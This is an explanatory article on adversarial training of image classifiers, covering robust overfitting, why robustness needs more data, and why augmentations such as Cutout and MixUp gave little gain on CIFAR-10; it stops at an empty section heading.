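# Data augmentation and generated training images in adversarial training

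## What is adversarial training, and what is robust overfitting?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail. It is the standard defence against adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to mislabel them. After adversarial training, a network can correctly classify altered versions of nearly all its training images but still misclassify about half of new images altered in the same way. Researchers have tried to narrow that gap by enlarging the training set. Some use data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images. Others add new photographs or, since about 2021, images from generative models.

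### Perturbations and budgets

Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation of an image x with correct class y is a change δ, within some agreed limit, for which the classifier assigns x + δ to a class other than y.

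The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Researchers choose it small enough that the picture should still show the same thing, and they measure the size of a change in two main ways. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value may change by more than ε, though all 3,072 may change at once. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5 or the nearly identical 128/255, which lets an attacker shift one colour value by half its range or every value by only about 2.3/255.

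### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower its average loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

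E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on an image, which amounts to attacking the current network. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking each batch afresh before updating the weights.

Exact solutions to the inner problem are out of reach for networks of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats a single step:

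$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of the 3,072 values rose. PGD uses only the sign of each rate, so every value moves up or down by the same step size α, commonly 2/255. The projection Π then brings any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. For example, if a value is already 7/255 above the original and the sign is positive again, the step takes it to 9/255 and the projection returns it to 8/255. PGD then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats, typically for about ten steps in training and 20 or 40 in testing (PGD-40 means 40 steps). Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the direction of the gradient, and the projection shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

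The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε, networks trained against it resisted that attack but showed no robustness to PGD. They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. On CIFAR-10, their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

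The drop on unmodified images is a recurring cost. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from the observation that an attack can succeed for two reasons. Either the network already gets the image wrong, or it gets the image right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The total error under attack is the sum of these two shares. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

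$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \cdot \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss on the clean image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities shift under attack. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets how much the KL term counts relative to the cross-entropy term. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, using a fairly small convolutional network called ResNet-18, accuracy under attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. The KL term doesn't use the label y, so TRADES can also learn from unlabeled images.

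### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the classifier still gets right. This estimate can be too high but not too low, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

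Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how common that error was. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model, which removes the risk that someone tunes them badly. Two are variants of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy, but when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss can become so small that it rounds to zero and the attack stops making progress. The other maximizes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's raw outputs. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

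AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For some defences, robust accuracy fell to almost zero. The established forms of adversarial training lost only a few points. TRADES went from 56.43% to 53.08%, and the model from Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack then became the basis of a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. The leaderboard ranks models at fixed budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on submitted scores. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization loop at test time, because these features often make attacks fail without making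 the model much more robust. If another attack has found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, a separate column shows it. The leaderboard also marks entries that used extra training data, since extra data gives a clear advantage. An early version used a footnote instead of this mark for a model trained on additional synthetic images.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, a network can train long enough to fit every image in the training set, and its accuracy on new images usually holds steady or keeps improving. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarial training behaves differently.

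Their main CIFAR-10 experiment repeated the one by Mądry and colleagues. It ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on the test images jumped to a peak of 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a researcher who watched only clean accuracy and the training loss would have seen nothing wrong.

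Rice and colleagues saw the same decline on the other datasets they tried. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. "Best" is the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
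| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet row is the least certain. It comes from continuing to train an existing model, and the final scores varied widely from epoch to epoch.

The learning-rate drop cannot fully explain the decline, although the timing on CIFAR-10 suggests that it is the cause. On SVHN the decline began before any drop, probably because that run started at a lower rate. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate gradually on CIFAR-10, the curves were smoother, but the decline was the same and the peak was lower. Changing the loss or the network size did not remove the decline either. Robust accuracy with TRADES fell from 55.0% to 49.4%, and wider networks were more robust overall but still finished well below their best.

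The first remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best epoch. Choosing that epoch on the test set would bias the evaluation, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set. With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the epoch was chosen on the test set. Penalizing large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting, gave the final model at most 47.0%, and the augmentations they tried did not beat early stopping either.

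Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could achieve most of the apparent gains from newer algorithms. The published TRADES result had come from a checkpoint soon after the first learning-rate drop. When they also stopped plain PGD training early, it reached 57.7% accuracy under the type of attack used in the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES.

Robust overfitting also appears in a later, more modern recipe. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used TRADES and a smoothly changing learning rate to train a WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and about 36 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 alone for 400 epochs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at epoch 91, at 54.37%, and fell to 45.29% over the remaining 309 epochs. In a similar comparison with larger batches, doubling the run to 800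 epochs improved neither the best nor the final robust accuracy.

Wang and colleagues put the final robust generalization gap, meaning robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, at nearly 60 points. That figure must be imprecise, because the final robust test accuracy was 46.47% under PGD-40, so the gap could be at most 53.5 points. Still, the training loss was approaching zero, and it is clear enough that the network had become robust on almost all of the training images and on fewer than half of the test images.

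Early stopping avoids the decline after the peak, but it cannot raise the peak. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that any method could remove the robust generalization gap entirely. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some sufficiently large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, if the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are suitably limited. According to their analysis, robust overfitting can be avoided, but some robust generalization gap will always remain. The proof does not show how to train such a network.

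*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared two CIFAR-10 runs, one on the usual training set and one with 500,000 extra images labeled by a classifier. Robust accuracy began to fall shortly after the learning-rate drop in the run on the usual set, but this fall disappeared completely in the run with extra images. The comparison leaves open what kinds of additional training input prevent the fall, and whether they have to come from outside the original 50,000 images.

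## Why does robustness need more training data than accuracy does?

A training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy and still far too small for robust accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple artificial dataset, where they could work out how many examples each goal requires (its sample complexity). They also trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), and found that a given accuracy under attack took many more images than the same accuracy without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

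### Two Gaussian classes

In the artificial dataset, an "image" x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average image is a vector μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. Each image is yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

Schmidt and colleagues gave μ a length of √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). In high dimensions, any single coordinate is then mostly noise, but a classifier can add up the weak evidence from all of them. A linear classifier does this by predicting the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of each coordinate times its weight in w. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), one labeled example (x, y) is enough to set the weights. With w = yx, the classifier has a high probability of getting at most 1% of new examples wrong.

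Under an ℓ∞ attack, the error of a linear classifier has an exact formula. The classifier is right about x + δ when y⟨w, x + δ⟩ is positive, so the attacker wants to make this number as small as possible. The best change to coordinate i is a full step of ε against the sign of yw_i, which lowers the total by ε|w_i|. Over all coordinates, the attacker removes ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Without an attack, y⟨w, x⟩ follows a normal distribution with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The robust error is therefore

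$$Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error.

Suppose that d = 10,000, every coordinate of μ is 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. Let w be the average of yx over n training examples. For a typical draw of the examples, the terms have these values:

| n | ⟨w, μ⟩ | ε‖w‖₁ | σ‖w‖₂ | Clean error | Robust error |
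|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,345 | 2,550 | 0.004% | 99.998% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,761 | 1,346 | near 0 | 71% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,529 | 935 | near 0 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,042 | 559 | near 0 | near 0 |

Robustness needs more data because of the term ε‖w‖₁. With one example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5, and about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. These errors largely cancel in ⟨w, μ⟩, which stays close to 10,000, but not in ‖w‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. The average absolute value is about 4.07, although the signal in each weight is only 1, so the attacker can subtract about twice ⟨w, μ⟩. With 100 examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average absolute value is 1.01, and the attacker can subtract only about half of ⟨w, μ⟩. The denominator also shrinks as n grows, but it is always positive, so it cannot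 by itself push the error above 50%.

In this example, setting w equal to μ gives a robust classifier with a robust error of Q(10), which is practically zero, but one training sample is not enough to find it.

The damage also depends on the attacker choosing the worst direction. If every coordinate moved up or down by 0.5 at random, the total would typically change by about 255 for the one-example classifier, compared with 20,345 in the worst case. This fits a more general proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) that, for some classes of classifiers, resisting all but a tiny share of perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning. Adversarial training is meant to resist the remaining share too, which can be why it needs so much data.

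### A lower bound for every algorithm

Averaging is only one way to learn, and a cleverer algorithm might need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that cleverness can help only slightly. In their theorem, the coordinates of μ are themselves random draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ = c₁d^(1/4). Every learning algorithm, linear or not, then has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically a coin toss, whenever

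$$n \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on d. For budgets up to 1/4, averaging reaches 1% robust error with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, so the two results differ only by the logarithm and constants. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows at least as fast as √d/log d, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

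The proof uses a perturbation that works against every classifier. The best possible estimate of μ from the training examples, m, is their average shrunk toward zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). Given the training data, new examples of class +1 scatter around m and those of class −1 scatter around −m, with the same spread. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so the image contains no information about the label.

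The vector m is small enough when its largest coordinate is below ε. When n is much smaller than σ², each coordinate has a typical size of √n/σ, and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that size. Requiring this to be below ε, with σ² proportional to √d, gives the bound above.

The theorem is useful mainly in high dimensions. At d = 10,000, with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5 as in the worked example, it rules nothing out, so another algorithm could conceivably do better than averaging. At d = 100 million, with σ = 50 and the same ε, one example still gives a clean error of about 0.003%, but every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50% with up to 14 examples.

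Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, later found how fast the best algorithm can approach the lowest achievable robust error in a Gaussian model of this kind. Its excess error above that minimum is of order d/n times roughly e^(−r²/8), where r is the separation between the classes relative to the noise, after allowing for the attack. Extra data therefore matter most when the attack leaves the classes barely separated.

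These results do not estimate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons why the bound could fail to apply to real images. The noise may be much smaller than in the model, or an algorithm may work well for the patterns that occur in real images and badly for most others. Such an algorithm requires prior knowledge. Convolutional networks already have some built in, and data augmentation can add more, since a shifted copy of a cat with the label "cat" is evidence that position does not matter. Later theory on the same model showed that the additional examples do not need labels.

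### Nearly binary images

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second artificial dataset, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Each class has a pattern of signs, and the two patterns are opposites. Each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. When τ is a suitable multiple of d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a clean error of 1%.

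Here, as in the Gaussian model, linear classifiers need more examples to be robust than to be accurate. For budgets about the size of τ, the number they need grows roughly as √d/log d. A simple nonlinear step, rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying, removes this extra requirement. Rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, because a coordinate of +1 stays positive and a coordinate of −1 stays negative. With this step, the classifier learned from one example has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1.

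MNIST digits are close to this model, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Robustness on CIFAR-10 is therefore more likely to require additional data, or knowledge about images beyond what simple thresholding can provide.

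### Cases in which more data hurts

Two papers from 2020 examine how adversarially trained models perform on unmodified test data. They therefore don't show that additional examples make a model less robust, though their titles seem to contradict the points above.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the difference in clean test loss between a robust model and an ordinary one. The models are linear classifiers with weights between −W and W, trained on Gaussian classes. The loss is −y⟨w, x⟩, which keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident. When the perturbation size ε is smaller than every coordinate of the class mean μ (all positive here), the gap first grows with more data and later shrinks toward zero. When ε is larger than every coordinate, the gap grows with each additional example and approaches a fixed limit.

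Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, described three regimes for the clean loss of the robust model alone. For small ε, more data always lowers the loss. For ε at or above the coordinates of μ, the loss eventually rises as data is added. For ε slightly below them, the loss falls, rises and then falls again.

The last of these regimes comes from an error in the proof, at least for the linear loss. The proof uses a formula from Chen and colleagues in which a robust weight w_j takes the opposite sign to u_j, the training average of yx in that coordinate, whenever |u_j| is below ε. But adversarial training with this loss maximizes w_ju_j − ε|w_j|, which is largest at w_j = 0 when |u_j| is below ε. With that correction, more data lowers the clean loss for every ε below the coordinates of μ. The results for larger ε mostly still hold. The loss eventually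 rises, and the gap between the models grows throughout, though only to half the stated limit.

Min and colleagues also gave evidence, independent of the formula, that the harmful range of ε can begin somewhat below μ. In a simulation that counted classification errors, with μ = σ = 1, the clean error rose and then fell as training data was added, for ε between about 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a wide margin, more data increased the clean loss at ε = 0.7 even though each coordinate of μ was 1.

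A two-dimensional example in the same paper shows the mechanism. Points of class +1 lie at height μ, and points of class −1 lie directly below them at height −μ. The height of the classifier's boundary can vary with horizontal position. Protecting a training point of class +1 requires lowering the boundary at that position to μ − ε. If ε is greater than 2μ, this is below −μ, so the unmodified point of class −1 is now on the wrong side. Training points at new positions create more of these errors.

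In each case the attack is strong relative to the distance between the classes. Once ε exceeds every coordinate of μ in the Gaussian model, the attacker can move the center of each class past the midpoint between them, and no linear classifier can be robust. Image benchmarks use perturbation budgets meant to leave the correct answer visible, so they should be far from this extreme. The two papers are better read as a warning that more data may not restore the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

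### Theory from 2026

Schmidt and colleagues proved their theorems for particular distributions of data. They left open how many examples robust learning needs in the PAC (probably approximately correct) framework, where the number must be enough for any distribution and the learner's error is compared with that of the best classifier in some class. For ordinary learning, the number depends on the VC dimension of the class, v, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, a number of examples proportional to v/α is enough to bring the error down to α, apart from a term for the chance of an unlucky sample.

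Adversarial training in its ideal form chooses the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that this can fail even when v = 1, as can any other method that must choose a classifier from the class. They found a more complicated method that always works, but the number of examples it provably needed could grow exponentially with v.

Two papers in August and September 2026 removed that exponential data requirement. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that about v/α examples are enough for robust learning too, when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved that robust learning matches the ordinary rate of v/α² when no classifier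 in the class is perfectly robust. In this worst-case sense, robustness increases the data needed by at most a constant factor.

Both methods use bagging, which trains many models on random parts of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in a given part with probability 1/2. To fool the vote, an attacker must find a single perturbation that fools at least half of the models, not just one of them. Hanneke and Shaeiri bounded how often this can happen by removing one training example at a time and testing the vote of models trained on the others against the removed example. At most 60v of the m examples can fail this test, so the share that fails is at most 60v/m.

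These results are compatible with the gap in the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers like those in the worked example have v = 10,000, so guaranteeing 1% error on every distribution takes on the order of a million examples, with or without an attacker. That guarantee has to cover the hardest distributions. The two Gaussian classes are much easier, which reduces the number of examples needed for clean accuracy far more than the number needed for robust accuracy. Natural images are also unlikely to be a worst case, so the 2026 theorems give little reason to expect the gap on CIFAR-10 to vanish.

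The vote can also require training many models. Montasser's method trains a number proportional to the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of points and classifiers and can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 for a class with VC dimension v. Montasser proved that for some classes, any method that makes fewer training runs than the dual VC dimension can fail, no matter how much data it has. For many natural classes, the dual VC dimension is much smaller than this maximum. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting in practice.

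More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, traced part of the robust generalization gap to noise in the training labels. They considered functions that predict a number and whose output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. If ν² is the part of the squared error that no function can avoid, R is the squared error on unmodified training data, and ε is an ℓ2 budget, then

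$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\;\ge\;\nu^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

A smooth function that fits noisy training values also fits them at nearby points, so its robust training loss is low, but its test loss cannot fall below ν². Noise can therefore explain why there is a gap between training and test loss. But the bound is largest when ε is zero, so it cannot explain why the gap is so much wider under attack.

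## Why did Cutout, MixUp and similar augmentations fail at first?

Data augmentation is the easiest way to enlarge a training set because it needs no new images. By 2020, several augmentations had clearly improved ordinary image classifiers. Three papers that year tried such methods in adversarial training and found that they barely improved robust accuracy or made it worse.

### What the augmentations do

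Pad-and-crop adds four pixels to each edge of a 32×32 image, then cuts a random 32×32 window from the 40×40 result. The object can move up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, which gives 81 possible positions, and the label stays the same. Many training recipes also flip half of the images left to right.

Cutout blanks out a square of the image. In the version that Rebuffi and colleagues used, the square is 16 pixels wide and filled with the dataset's average colour. Its centre can lie anywhere in the image, so part of the square may fall outside. Again, the label does not change.

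MixUp blends two training images, x₁ and x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

Each label is a list of class probabilities, so a blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture has the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The weight λ is a random draw from the Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 1/2. At α = 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A smaller α favours values near 0 and 1, and a larger α favours values near 1/2. About two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image when α = 0.2, compared with only about 12% when α = 1.4.

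CutMix pastes a square patch of one image into another and splits the label between the two images in proportion to area. For example, pasting a 16×16 patch of a dog into a 32×32 picture of a cat gives a label of one-quarter dog and three-quarters cat. Rebuffi and colleagues drew the patch's share of the area uniformly at random.

In adversarial training, the training program makes a new random version of an image each time the image is used, and PGD then attacks that version. The attack can therefore change every pixel, including blank and pasted ones. Rebuffi and colleagues tried augmenting after the attack and found it significantly worse. A patch added after the attack covers part of the perturbation, so the network trains against a weaker attack.

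### Pad-and-crop helps a great deal

Augmentation can help adversarial training, despite the 2020 results. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and reached 42.27% robust accuracy. With pad-and-crop, the same network reached 53.66%. They stopped both runs early, so the difference of more than 11 points is between the best checkpoints, and pad-and-crop did more than slow down robust overfitting.

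The standard recipe already included pad-and-crop, which the 2020 papers used as their starting point. Their negative results concern more elaborate augmentations.

### The negative results of 2020

Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and MixUp as remedies for robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with Cutout patches from 2 to 20 pixels wide and MixUp α from 0.2 to 2.0. The highest robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% for Cutout, with a 14-pixel patch, and 50.9% for MixUp, with α = 1.4. Early stopping without either augmentation reached 53.1%.

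Combining the augmentations with early stopping did not help much. The best Cutout checkpoint had 53.3% robust accuracy, the same as the best checkpoint without Cutout, and the best MixUp checkpoint had 53.7%. Even MixUp's 0.4-point advantage is doubtful, because each figure is the highest point of its curve on the test set. Choosing the highest point favours noisy curves, and robust accuracy with MixUp still varied by more than a point between the last few epochs.

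Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, repeated the comparison with the same settings, running each method five times. Their method, AWP, attacks the network's weights as well as its input images during training. The table shows average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training method | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, final |
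|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 52.79% | 44.44% | 69.15% | 65.93% |
| With Cutout | 52.78% | 50.37% | 69.38% | 67.68% |
| With MixUp | 52.87% | 49.76% | 70.11% | 68.20% |
| With AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 72.69% | 72.08% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, robust accuracy fell by 8.4 points after its peak with the standard recipe, but by only 2.4 points with Cutout and 3.1 with MixUp. The peaks were within a tenth of a point of each other. MixUp did, however, raise the ℓ2 peak by about one point. AWP raised the ℓ∞ peak by 2.6 points using the same 50,000 images, so the standard recipe had not reached the highest robust accuracy possible with those images.

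In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) relied on Rice and colleagues' findings for Cutout and MixUp and tested other augmentations. Their baseline, a WRN-28-10 with random shifts and flips, averaged 50.80% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a spread of 0.23 points. They measured robust accuracy with a demanding combination of attacks that includes the two PGD variants in AutoAttack.

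AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image operations that a search procedure selected for ordinary accuracy, gave 50.37%. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of the same image, gave 50.12%. RandAugment, which chooses its operations at random, gave 47.37%. When the training set included 500,000 extra photographs, all three also lowered the score from the baseline of 58.41%, RandAugment by almost six points and the other two by about 1.8 points each.

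Changes in colour had mixed effects. Turning one-fifth of the images grey raised robust accuracy by 0.69 points without the extra photographs and by 0.29 points with them. When Gowal and colleagues also varied the colours at random, stronger variation tended to lower robust accuracy, which fell to 49.51% at the highest strength.

The experiments with AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix were less thorough than those with Cutout and MixUp. Gowal and colleagues used the default settings, which other researchers had tuned mainly for ordinary training on ImageNet, and noted that the methods would need further tuning to compete. They also stopped every run early, so their results show how the augmentations affected peak robust accuracy but not whether they slowed its later decline.

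### Less decline, but no higher peak

Early stopping could match Cutout and MixUp because it avoids the same decline in robust test accuracy more simply. In a standard run by Wu and colleagues, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. At about that point, the network correctly classified roughly 60% of attacked training images and about 53% of attacked test images. By epoch 200, the figures were 84% and 43%, so most of the robust generalization gap developed after the peak.

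Augmentations that make training images harder to memorize help mainly in this later period, so early stopping, which discards the period, also discards most of their benefit. At the peak, memorization was a smaller problem. The network still failed on about 40% of attacked training images, and making those images more varied or harder to recognize would not obviously help.

CutMix can completely prevent robust overfitting without producing a better checkpoint than pad-and-crop. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with CutMix, its robust accuracy stayed level after the learning-rate cut. Yet an early-stopped CutMix model reached only about 52.5% robust accuracy, slightly below the 53.66% for pad-and-crop.

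### Robust underfitting

Robust underfitting, the opposite failure, occurs when the training task is so hard that the network does not learn to resist attacks well, even on its training images. Rice and colleagues saw signs of both failures. Weak augmentation did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong augmentation kept the network from learning well. With MixUp at α = 1.4, even clean accuracy ended at 76.7%, compared with 81.8% for early stopping alone.

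Rebuffi and colleagues showed the trade-off by varying α in MixUp, without weight averaging. When α was close to 0, most blends were almost identical to one of the original images, and robust accuracy fell after the learning-rate cut, as it does without MixUp. When α was large, many blends mixed two images almost equally. Robust accuracy then no longer fell after the cut, but it was low throughout. No value of α both reached pad-and-crop's peak robust accuracy and prevented the later drop.

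In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that small values of α worked best in their experiments, with or without averaging, although Rice and colleagues had recommended 1.4. Much of the difference may come from how each group chose its models. Rice and colleagues picked α by the accuracy at the end of training, when strong augmentation helps by limiting the decline in accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues stopped early, so there was little decline to prevent, and strong augmentation mostly caused underfitting. The two groups also used different networks and training losses, which could have contributed.

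### Are augmented images too similar to the originals?

One proposed explanation for the failure is that augmented images contain too little new content. To test this, Rebuffi and colleagues made 10,000 images with each augmentation and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other augmented images. They measured distance with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images and agrees better with human judgements of similarity than a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

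| Source of the images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another image from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.93% | 0.32% | 3.75% |
| Cutout | 94.15% | 0.22% | 5.63% |
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% |
| Additional photographs | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% |

The additional photographs were about as likely to resemble a test image as a training image. The augmented images almost always resembled the training images, because they are pieces or blends of those images.

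In the Gaussian model from the previous section, suppose we make many copies of one example and blank out random coordinates in each. The average of these copies is the original example multiplied by a constant, so a linear classifier with this average as its weights makes the same predictions as one that uses the original example. Averaging doesn't cancel the noise because every copy contains the same noise as the original. A second independent example would have different noise, so averaging it with the first would cancel some of it.

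Similarity to the originals can explain why augmentation cannot replace new photographs, but not which augmentations work. Pad-and-crop changes an image less than the others do and helps far more. It adds the correct information that a small shift does not change what a photograph shows. The best strength also depends on the method. MixUp worked best when its blends stayed close to the originals, while Cutout worked best with a window 18 to 20 pixels wide, which can hide more than a third of the image.

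Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that the kind of change an augmentation makes matters more than its size. Blending two images disturbs fine detail such as edges and textures everywhere, whereas a patch leaves the detail intact on either side of its border. To support this, they tested each RandAugment operation separately at two strengths. Inverting the colours gave robust accuracy 6.8 and 5.2 points below that of the median operation. Posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels, was 0.6 points below the median at one strength and 4.2 at the other.

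This is only moderate support. The validation set had 1,024 images, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Inverting an image also keeps every edge in place, so the large harm it does must have another cause, perhaps that the colours no longer resemble those in any test image.

### Is the network too small?

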